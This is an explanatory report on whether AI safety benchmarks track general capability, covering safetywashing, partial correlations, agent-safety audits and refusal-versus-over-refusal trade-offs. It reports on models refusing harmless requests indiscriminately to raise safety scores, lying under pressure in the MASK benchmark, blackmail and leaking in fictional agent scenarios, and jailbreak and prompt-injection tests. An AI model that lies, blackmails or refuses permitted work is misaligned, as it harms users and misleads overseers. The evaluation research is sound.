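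Supporters of a single scale argue that one number predicts most benchmark scores and relates closely to time horizons, and that more elaborate statistical models add only a few percentage points. Those who favour several abilities argue that the single scale's errors are systematic, differ between developers, and may matter most when someone is choosing between two AI models of similar overall strength. Both positions are consistent with a large first factor and several small ones, because a general ability plus differences between subjects can be mathematically equivalent to several correlated abilities, as the rotation example shows.

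Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how researchers count factors and select models and tasks. Zhu cites an analysis by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks, but that analysis used the Kaiser criterion and a cumulative-variance threshold, which tend to keep more factors than parallel analysis does. The choice of models also matters. Zhu's first factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the common variance when each reasoning setting was a separate entry, and 90.2 per cent with one entry per model. Wang's comparison of full and top-half panels showed that a narrower range of ability weakens the first dimension, and adding human test-takers introduces differences that model-only comparisons would miss. Broader sets of tasks also leave more room for separate factors.

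These choices do not explain everything. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were better at reasoning (r = 0.44) but worse at predicting text (r = −0.50). In Hardy and colleagues' leaderboard data, larger models had much more general ability, but size had little relation to most of the benchmark-specific abilities. Six of the seven training categories had opposite associations with the abilities specific to MATH and MuSR. For example, models with a chat template did better than expected on MATH and worse than expected on MuSR. This suggests that training style partly explains the negative correlation between those two benchmarks in the curated panel of 188 models.

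All this evidence is observational, and models that differ in training usually differ in other ways too. A direct test would train copies of one model on a single skill and measure whether unrelated skills improve. Epoch AI suggests a cheaper test, which is to find an unusual benchmark that developers could not have trained their models for and check whether scores on it correlate with general capability. This is difficult because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

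## Checking whether a safety metric tracks general capability

If capability benchmarks rise together, safety metrics may rise with them, and a developer could improve its safety scores just by training a more capable model. An auditor can test for this by correlating each safety metric with a capability score. A further calculation shows whether two safety metrics still correlate among equally capable models.

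### From capability benchmarks to a capability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, introduced the first three of these steps:

1. Run every model in the panel on a set of capability benchmarks.
2. Standardize the scores and extract their first component. Each model's value on that component is its capability score.
3. Orient each safety metric so that higher means safer, and find its rank correlation with the capability score.
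4. Correlate the safety metrics with one another again, after removing the part of each that capability predicts.

The safety metrics have to stay out of step 2. Otherwise each one would correlate with the component partly because its own variation is included in it. The exact weights on the capability benchmarks matter less. In the comments under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's post about its paper, one of the researchers expected a plain average of those benchmarks to give very similar results.

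### Partial correlation

Step 4 uses a partial correlation. For safety metrics A and B and capability score G, it is

r(AB, given G) = (r(AB) − r(AG) × r(BG)) / √((1 − r(AG)²) × (1 − r(BG)²))

This is the same as predicting A and B separately from G with straight lines, then correlating the two sets of prediction errors. The rank version converts all three variables to ranks first.

Suppose A and B correlate at 0.60, and their correlations with capability are 0.80 and 0.70. If capability were all they had in common, they would correlate at 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. That leaves 0.04, and dividing by √(0.36 × 0.51), or 0.43, gives a partial correlation of 0.09. Other values lead to very different results:

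| A with B | A with capability | B with capability | A with B, given capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.77 |

In the last row the metrics look unrelated only because capability raises one and lowers the other. Among equally capable models they agree strongly.

Adjusting for a capability score removes only as much capability as the score captures. Suppose two safety metrics each correlate at 0.8 with true capability and share nothing else, so they correlate with each other at 0.64. If the capability score has a reliability of 0.7, its correlation with each metric drops to 0.67, and the partial correlation between the metrics is 0.35 instead of zero. An auditor could easily mistake the remaining correlation for a common safety trait. The same thing happens when the capability benchmarks omit a skill that both safety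 tests require.

### What the *Safetywashing* analysis found

Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, studied 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions. All had open weights. Across 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, the first component explained 78.3 per cent of the variance among the base models and 70.8 per cent among the chat models. These are the correlations between the chat models' capability scores and some of the safety metrics:

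| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 |
| Supervising models that know more than their supervisors | GPQA | 0.78 |
| | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Coping with tricky or altered text | ANLI | 0.82 |
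| | AdvGLUE | 0.66 |
| Social bias | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Human-written prompts | −0.31 |
| | Prompts written by another model | −0.43 |
| Ethical conduct in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking hazardous knowledge | WMDP, three subjects | −0.81 to −0.88 |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated highly with capability. For comparison, it cites a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

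The paper classifies any correlation below 0.40 as low, but that cutoff is imprecise. With 26 models, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.02 to 0.68, and eight of the 26 are different sizes of one model, Qwen1.5, so they are not fully independent. The conclusions about TruthfulQA and WMDP still hold, but the claim that bias scores are unrelated to capability is much less certain.

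A benchmark's subject doesn't reliably predict how its scores correlate with general capability. Researchers have used the term "adversarial robustness" for both coping with altered text and resisting jailbreaks, but the first correlates positively with capability and the second negatively. Ethics benchmarks also differ in their correlations. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize what is right, whereas MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves. Ren and colleagues think this difference may matter, but they warn against relying on it without measuring the correlation.

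The reported correlations change little when base models replace chat models, except for jailbreaks. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks has a correlation of −0.79 with general capability among base models and −0.31 among chat models. This is likely because base models have no refusal training, so weak ones "resist" mainly by failing to write coherent harmful text. Chat models have had different amounts and kinds of safety training, which adds variation unrelated to capability. The correlation therefore depends on both the benchmark and how the models were trained.

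### One property, two scoring rules

The clearest case in *Safetywashing* is calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Two common measures of calibration on the same test, MMLU, differed sharply in how strongly they correlated with the chat models' accuracy. With both measures reversed so that higher is better, the correlation was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for the root mean square calibration error.

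The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The Brier score combines calibration error with a second part that depends only on accuracy. Suppose one model is always 60 per cent confident and is right 60 per cent of the time, while another is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their raw Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Lower is better, so the second model looks much better. The Brier score is still useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy hardly changes.

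Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety evaluation report its correlation with capability, and that designers look for measures that separate safety from capability, as calibration error does. They want developers to claim safety progress only when safety has improved more than capability gains alone would produce. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version of *Safetywashing*, they advise safety researchers to prioritize metrics that do not correlate highly with scale.

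### What later studies confirm and complicate

Several members of the team applied this advice in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which separates honesty from accuracy by questioning a model twice about the same fact. A neutral prompt elicits what the model believes, and another prompt gives it a reason to say something false. A model is lying if it contradicts its own belief under pressure, whereas a sincere wrong answer is only inaccurate. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. TruthfulQA, which many developers had treated as an honesty test, correlates positively with compute, as accuracy does.

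*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to take dangerous actions as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and capability. It measured capability by the models' LMArena ratings, which come from users' votes. *Safetywashing* had classed these ratings, under their older name, Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark.

Comparing models within a family removes some of the differences between developers. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Two newer Gemini models gained about 0.6 points on capability over an older one, but only 0.05 and 0.11 on avoiding harm. So safety and capability scores can correlate strongly across developers even if a developer's stronger models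 are no safer than its weaker ones.

### An audit of four agent-safety benchmarks

The July 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues is the most thorough application of the procedure to AI agents. They ran up to 22 models from nine developers on R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and AgentDojo to see whether one of these benchmarks could replace another when a developer chooses a model. They measured capability as the average of standardized scores on MMLU and GPQA.

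R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Since 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

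Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. F1 gives no direct credit for recognizing a safe record. Two alternatives do: specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels as safe, and balanced accuracy, the average of specificity and recall. The choice also determines how much R-Judge looks like a capability test:

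| R-Judge score | Result of always answering "unsafe" | Correlation with MMLU, 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.40 |
| Specificity | 0 | 0.16 |

Refusal tests have a similar weakness. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, point out that a model can raise its average safety score by indiscriminately refusing more requests.

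The benchmarks ranked the models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, the worst on R-Judge's specificity and second worst on InjecAgent. Since AgentHarm counts failed attempts as safe, this small model may have ranked first partly because it couldn't complete the tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) had earlier compared 12 models on four agent benchmarks and also found no agreement, with a Kendall's W of 0.10. Kendall's W is 1 when all rankings match and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings.

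An early correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge's specificity and AgentHarm's safety score suggested a trade-off, in which models that were better at recognizing harmless actions were also more willing to do harm. In Wang and colleagues' larger panel of 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. The early figure was never strong evidence, because its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.94 to 0.22. But the later figure's interval runs from −0.45 to 0.48, so a moderate trade-off remains possible.

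They then compared the benchmarks with three outside measures: success at customer-service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios, and resistance to jailbreaks. The first row shows ordinary correlations with capability, and the others are partial correlations that adjust for it:

| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
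| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

The only correlation that stands out is the 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance. Capability can't explain much of it, since capability barely correlates with jailbreak resistance in this panel. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement is convergence between two measures of the same behavior and isn't evidence about general safety. AgentHarm scores were unrelated to how often models refused harmless prompts (a correlation of −0.01 across 17 models), which counts against the explanation that some models do well on both tests by refusing indiscriminately.

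The panel is too small to settle several questions. The near-zero correlations with task success do not show that safety scores are independent of it, because for AgentHarm the interval from resampling developers runs from −0.79 to 0.23. The estimate of 0.72 depends on missing data. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result, and if both had scored 0.90 for safety, the estimate would be 0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.90. AgentDojo and InjecAgent should have agreed because both test resistance to hidden instructions, but only five models completed AgentDojo. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, not planning or tool use, so the adjusted figures may still reflect an agent's practical skill.

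The correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding blackmail is also unstable. When Wang and colleagues added newer models, bringing the total to 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.22. They can't tell whether the relationship has changed in newer models or was never that strong.

### Does a high correlation make a safety metric worthless?

Ren and colleagues argue that a safety metric highly correlated with capability scores adds little information to those scores and gives developers the wrong incentive. Any developer with enough computing power can improve it without doing safety research. Ren and colleagues compare treating such a metric as distinct from capability to the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names. Larger models will improve on these metrics anyway, so safety researchers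 should spend their time on problems that persist or get worse as models become stronger.

A counterargument is that capability prevents some kinds of harm. A model that knows more medicine gives fewer dangerous answers by mistake, which benefits patients whether the improvement comes from safety work or a larger training run. Ren and colleagues accept much of this. If a benchmark captures a real safety property and correlates with capability, they expect stronger models to have more of that property. In their post, they describe the ideal as training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. On that view, a rising correlation could be a sign of success.

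A reader of the post objected that newer models are more capable but their developers have probably also done more safety work on them, so a high correlation may partly reflect that work. The reader added that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing more models with special safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on both the models and the capability benchmarks. The researcher defended them as a starting point for asking which problems will persist, but thought the method made most sense among models with similar training. Results on TruthfulQA support this caution. Larger models at first did worse because they repeated popular misconceptions more often, and the trend reversed only with still larger models.

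Correlation also doesn't measure how much a metric improves with capability. Suppose a metric has a 0.9 correlation with capability but rises only from 90 to 92 between the weakest and strongest models. If a safety technique raised it to 98, the effect would be obvious despite the high correlation. Another reader suggested reporting the spread of scores alongside the correlation, and the researcher largely agreed.

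The incentive argument is stronger than the claim that a correlated metric is redundant, because a model's score is useful even when its rank is predictable from general capability. A low correlation also doesn't make a metric good, since pure noise would be unrelated to capability too.

### "This model is safer" and "our safety work made it safer"

Much of the dispute comes from confusing the claim that a model is safer with the claim that safety work made it safer. Showing that a model behaves more safely takes a valid test and a difference larger than the noise, whatever caused the improvement. Showing that safety work caused it requires an estimate of what the score would have been without that work.

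The trend across other models gives a rough estimate of how much of a safety gain capability predicts. Suppose the trend is a 5-point rise in safety score for each unit of capability, and a developer's new model is one unit more capable than its predecessor and scores 7 points higher. The developer can report a 7-point gain, but only 2 of those points are beyond what capability predicts. If models typically fall 4 points above or below the trend, even those 2 points could be due to chance.

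This estimate can also give safety work too little credit. If the developers of the most capable models also invest the most in safety, the trend includes the effects of their safety work, and adjusting for capability removes those effects. It is better to test a safety technique directly by training two copies of the same model, one with the technique and one without, and comparing their safety and capability scores.

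Wang and colleagues' data suggest that developers' choices matter. On avoiding blackmail and leaks, o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok-4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19, although the three have similar capability scores. More capable models tended to be safer on this measure at Anthropic and OpenAI (correlations of 0.71 and 0.59) but less safe at Google and Mistral (−0.60 and −1.00). Each correlation comes from only four to eight models, and none shows which choices mattered.

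Sometimes a high safety score comes from something outside the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores because a moderation filter blocked the prompts before they reached either model. The filter does protect customers who use the filtered service, but the scores are no evidence that the models would refuse the same prompts. Anyone who removed the filter would have to test the models again.

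### Negative correlations also carry capability information

Ren and colleagues reversed the scoring of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, so that wrong answers raise the safety score. On the biosecurity questions, this score has a correlation of −0.88 with general capability. A reader can use that correlation to predict the ranking of models as accurately as one of +0.88, so adding WMDP to a suite of capability benchmarks adds little statistical breadth.

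Ren and colleagues conclude that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing. This is right in the sense that making a model more capable can't improve its score, but making it weaker can. The smallest models look safest because they know the least. Averaging WMDP with TruthfulQA would hide the effect of capability on both scores, since it pushes them in opposite directions.

A strong negative trend between capability and WMDP safety scores makes exceptions informative. If a new model is more capable than its predecessor and its safety score still rises, general capability is an unlikely explanation. The developer may have removed hazardous knowledge from the model or trained it to refuse questions about hazardous topics. An auditor can distinguish the two by counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

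## What refusal, bias and truthfulness benchmarks measure in common

Safety scores can share traits other than general capability. For example, a model that refuses readily does well on every benchmark that rewards refusal, however capable it is, and badly on any benchmark that penalizes refusing harmless requests. Researchers often look for this kind of overlap in answers to individual items, usually with item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that predicts each answer from the AI model's ability and the item's properties.

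### How item response theory describes an item

In the two-parameter version, the chance of a safe response is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The Epoch Capabilities Index fits this curve to whole benchmarks, but here it describes a single item. The AI model's ability, θ, here means its tendency to give the response the benchmark rewards. The item's difficulty is b, and its discrimination is a.

If a request for help hot-wiring a car without setting off the alarm has a b of 0.5 and an a of 2, a model with an ability of 0.5 refuses it half the time. A model with an ability of 1.5 refuses it 88 per cent of the time, and one with an ability of −0.5 refuses it 12 per cent of the time. If a were only 0.5, the last two figures would be 62 and 38 per cent, and a single refusal would be weak evidence of which model was stricter.

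The simpler one-parameter version gives every item the same discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected it because their estimates of discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark. These estimates are unstable when there are few models. The 25 AdvBench items that looked most discriminating in one half of their panel kept only 28 per cent of that discrimination in the other half. This rose to 68 per cent when the researchers added assumptions that pull extreme estimates inward.

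### Three factors in eight benchmarks

The team ran 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,067 usable items. They estimated one ability per model for each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score for every item. Three factors came out:

| Factor | Benchmark | Intended to test | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge |
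| | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned AI judge |
| | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge |
| | OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | AI judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Similarity to reference answers |
| | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching |
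| | Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, so they are close to duplicates. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.67 and −0.77. Refusal strictness is almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01) but correlates with contextual harm at 0.65.

One factor explains 47 per cent of the variance in the models' abilities, two explain 69 per cent and three explain 77 per cent. A single safety trait can be rejected with confidence, because the one-factor model has an RMSEA of 0.32, far above any usual limit. It is unclear whether two or three factors are needed. The fit index CFI and one form of parallel analysis support three, but the form based on principal components supports two. The third factor also adds only 8 per cent of the variance of the eight benchmarks, less than a single benchmark's share. In a separate analysis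 of single items, one criterion (BIC) selected two dimensions, and each added dimension improved predictions for unseen models by less than the one before. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the firm result.

The factor names can also mislead. Of the two benchmarks behind "truthfulness", only TruthfulQA was meant to test it. The other, Do-Not-Answer, tests refusal, and the paper doesn't explain why the two group together. The factors also don't capture every relationship between benchmarks, since AHB and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56 even though they belong to nearly independent factors.

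### How refusing everything raises a refusal score

A program that answered every request with "I can't help with that" would score 100 per cent on the five harm-refusal benchmarks in the table and zero on OR-Bench-Hard. Its unweighted average across the six would be 83 per cent.

The three correlations among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard average −0.18, so a combined score mixes opposing signals. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score, which measures over-refusal, raises the average to 0.78, and 25 well-chosen items then predict the combined ranking almost perfectly (0.96, up from 0.79). But the new score measures strictness, so a program that refuses everything would rank first.

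Two quantities from signal detection theory, which *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies to refusals, separate strictness from good judgement. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve (50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1). Then

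d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

A higher d′ means that refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that the model refuses more of everything. Here are three invented models:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Stricter model | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 |
| More accurate model | 98% | 16% | 3 | −0.5 |

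The last two models score the same on a benchmark of harmful requests. Only their responses to harmless requests show that the stricter model is no better than the original at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

### When the trade-off appears across models

These definitions also explain why studies disagree about the trade-off. If d′ and c are unrelated across a panel, the correlation between z(H) and z(F) is

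r = (Var(c) − Var(d′/2)) / (Var(c) + Var(d′/2))

When models differ mainly in strictness (c), those that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. When they differ mainly in how well they tell the requests apart (d′), the relationship reverses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.7, once its sign is reversed. A correlation of 0.7 would require the variance of c to be nearly six times that of d′/2.

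*PowerBench* (2026) notes that earlier work on two over-refusal benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, had already found that models which refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more safe ones. In the 53-model panel of Desai and colleagues, refusal and over-refusal scores (higher is better for both) correlate at −0.42 on average. The correlation is −0.51 for models released before October 2024 and −0.30 for later ones. This may mean that the trade-off is easing, although each half has fewer than 30 models.

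The main contrary evidence comes from Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. Across 21 open-weight models, they found a correlation of −0.03 between refusing harmless prompts and producing unsafe content in response to toxic ones. Five of the models show how varied the combinations are on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe responses to toxic prompts |
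|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata is the clearest evidence against using a refusal rate as a safety score, since it refuses two in five harmless prompts and still often complies with toxic ones. Qwen does well on both measures. The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than these cases because, with only 21 models, its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, which includes the −0.42 from the larger panel. The two studies also measure different things. Al Hasan and Biswas count a helpful but harmless answer to a toxic prompt as safe, so a model can avoid unsafe responses without refusing.

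Experiments on single models show that the trade-off is real but not fixed. In *OPIUM* (2026), altering Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity to push it towards refusal cut harmful compliance from 32.5 to 14.1 per cent, but also cut full compliance with harmless requests from 56.3 to 38.4 per cent. If anything short of full compliance with a harmless request counts as a refusal, c fell from −0.15 to −0.69, while d′ rose only from 0.61 to 0.78. The paper's own method gave 27.5 per cent harmful compliance and 61.3 per cent full compliance with harmless requests, both better than the original model. It kept c about the same and raised d′ to 0.89.

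Training can have a similar effect. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on responses that gave the reasons for declining but omitted the refusal statement. The models refused fewer harmless requests and showed no consistent loss on four jailbreak benchmarks. A developer can therefore improve both scores, and readers cannot tell whether this happened if a system card reports only one of them.

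### Does the contextual harm factor reflect string matching?

AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the pair behind the doubtful third factor, are the only two of the eight benchmarks that use string matching, which looks for set phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". They correlate at 0.58, and part of that correlation could come from how models word their refusals.

A model's wording can greatly affect its measured refusal rate. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares string matching with judged outcomes on the same prompts. String matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8 per cent, against a judged 20.9 per cent, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which tends to refuse conversationally, the figures were 7.0 and 11.5 per cent. String matching therefore made GPT-5 mini appear to refuse nearly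 five times as often as Claude Opus 5, when the judged ratio was less than two. If two benchmarks both reward stock phrases, models that use them will score higher on both, and a factor analysis will find a shared trait.

This explanation is an inference that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not discuss, and one of their results suggests it is incomplete. AdvBench and Health-ORSC do not show the same conflict with OR-Bench-Hard as the other refusal tests do. Wording alone would blur that conflict but probably not remove it. Perhaps refusing AdvBench's blunt requests takes less strictness than refusing borderline ones. Rescoring the stored responses to both benchmarks with one AI judge would help settle the question. If the correlation of 0.58 fell sharply, the factor would be mostly a scoring effect.

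### Fifty-six benchmarks sorted by label

Eight benchmarks can show only a few overlaps. Desai and colleagues worked with 56, of which 17 are meant to measure capability and 39 safety, and dropped eight that could not rank models reliably. They labelled each benchmark by what its designers said it measured, using four capability labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety labels, such as refusal, bias and privacy. They then checked the labels for convergence (agreement between benchmarks with the same label) and discrimination (weaker agreement between benchmarks with different labels).

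Capability benchmarks with the same label correlate with each other, but those with different labels correlate just as strongly, except in summarization. Safety benchmarks with the same label often don't correlate. Their average correlation is 0.29 lower than that of capability benchmarks with the same label, and many pairs that share a refusal, safety detection or bias label have correlations near or below zero. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tend to correlate slightly more with capability benchmarks than with other safety benchmarks (an average difference of 0.04 in the size of the correlation).

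The researchers also checked these results at the level of individual items. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted a one-parameter IRT model twice, once with a single ability for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each, and compared how well each version predicted held-out answers. When both benchmarks had the same label, separate abilities improved the AUC by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks. The gain was smaller for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark (0.011) than for two reasoning benchmarks (0.016).

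Refusal paired with over-refusal had the largest gain of all, at 0.062, but this is weak evidence for two traits. A shared ability in this kind of model must push both scores the same way, so it cannot represent one trait that raises one score and lowers the other. For this reason, Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores before comparing them with capability, but they describe no such reversal for over-refusal. The gain may therefore come from the opposite directions of the scores, and it may not contradict the three-factor study, which puts refusal and over-refusal on a single axis.

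To test individual labels, the researchers compared a benchmark's average absolute correlation with benchmarks under its own label and with those under a rival label. By this test, BBQ accuracy fits reasoning better than bias by 0.15 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). DecodingTrust-Fair, which asks models to predict whether a described person earns more than $50,000, fits knowledge better than bias by 0.14. A model that knows more about real income inequality may produce larger gaps between groups and so look less fair. OR-Bench, by contrast, clearly fits over-refusal better than any capability label they tried.

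Desai and colleagues warn that weak correlations do not prove that benchmarks are bad, because a concept can have many aspects that need not vary together. Their example is the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five distinct signs of health. Two bias benchmarks may likewise test different and equally legitimate kinds of bias, in which case neither is faulty but one cannot replace the other. Vague definitions make it hard to tell whether a weak correlation reflects such a difference or a faulty benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half relied on a contested definition of their concept or gave none.

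A general capability component can produce the stronger agreement among capability benchmarks, however loosely their designers defined "reasoning". Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for such a component, so the stronger agreement is not proof of better design either.

### Shared format or shared concept?

Campbell and Fiske's warning about shared methods applies to the bias benchmarks. Correlations between one benchmark's scores for different groups (such as BBQ on gender and BBQ on race) are on average 0.72 higher than correlations between different benchmarks' scores for the same group. What a bias score measures evidently depends more on the benchmark than on the group.

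Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the pair shared a concept label and whether it shared a format (multiple choice, free text with exact matching, or free text with an AI judge). The coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared concept. When they compared AI-judged benchmarks with all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

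The second result can't support a conclusion about AI judges, because every refusal benchmark in the analysis except SGBench-mcq uses one and no reasoning or comprehension benchmark does. The labels "AI-judged" and "refusal" therefore cover almost the same benchmarks. The concept labels also had little chance to help, because reasoning and comprehension benchmarks rank models so similarly. The evidence that separates format from concept comes mainly from one informative case, SGBench-mcq, a multiple-choice refusal test that clusters with other multiple-choice tests.

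Changing the judge on four benchmarks did not change the result, so the quirks of one judge are probably not the cause. Free-text refusal tests could still agree either because they measure the same trait or because they elicit and grade it in similar ways. A developer could find out which by giving the same models the same harmful requests in several formats, as Campbell and Fiske's design requires.

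### Is refusal one trait across topics and languages?

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, report that safety is "primarily unidimensional". They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts that covers 18 types of harm in ten languages, and collected ten responses to each prompt from 61 model configurations. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above their threshold of 3. Models that refused one type of harm generally refused the others.

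On a second multilingual set, XSafety, the eigenvalue ratio was 3.31, which the researchers call borderline. The panel is also effectively smaller than its 61 configurations, because these are 16 base models at different randomness settings, and each model behaves almost identically across settings. The researchers repeated their IRT analysis with one configuration per model and got much the same results, but they do not report the eigenvalue ratio for that analysis.

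This finding is compatible with the three factors because the studies were designed differently. MultiJail contains harmful requests and no tests of over-refusal or truthfulness, so it could not have revealed a truthfulness factor. The 0.89 correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench would also predict a single dimension of refusal. Zhang and colleagues used one prompt set, one format and one AI judge, which makes harm types look more alike. In the eight-benchmark study, each benchmark kept its own scoring method, and this makes the benchmarks look less alike. Noise also makes the results of item-level studies differ more. In a simulation with one true trait, Zhang and colleagues found that the first component explained only 24 per cent of the variance with one response per prompt, but 73 per cent with ten.

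Refusal may still divide along lines other than topic. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HarmBench on its own, using 398 items and 81 models. They compared statistical models by log-loss, a measure of error in predicting unseen responses:

| Structure | Log-loss |
|---|---|
| One trait | 0.470 |
| One trait, with a minimum pass rate for each item | 0.322 |
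| Three traits: direct requests, requests with a longer context, requests for copyrighted text | 0.258 |
| Seven traits, one for each harm topic | 0.255 |

Most of the fall from 0.470 to 0.258 comes from allowing a minimum pass rate, so the full drop overstates the case for several traits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that HarmBench was the only one of their eight benchmarks where such a minimum improved the fit, and they suspect lenient judging. The remaining improvement, from 0.322 to 0.258, still favours three traits. Splitting the items by topic instead gains almost nothing further. Reproducing a song's lyrics and explaining how to make a weapon are both HarmBench failures, but a model's record on one only imperfectly predicts its record on the other.

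Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a single direction linked to safety refusals from a model's internal activity nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests on two sets of prompts. It also nearly eliminated refusals of harmless requests, which fits a shared mechanism. But models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests they had reasons other than safety to decline.

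Models also differ in the language in which they are least safe. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 from Grok, while GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. An English-only suite would miss this contrast between developers, even with 18 harm categories.

### One trait with several names, and several traits with one name

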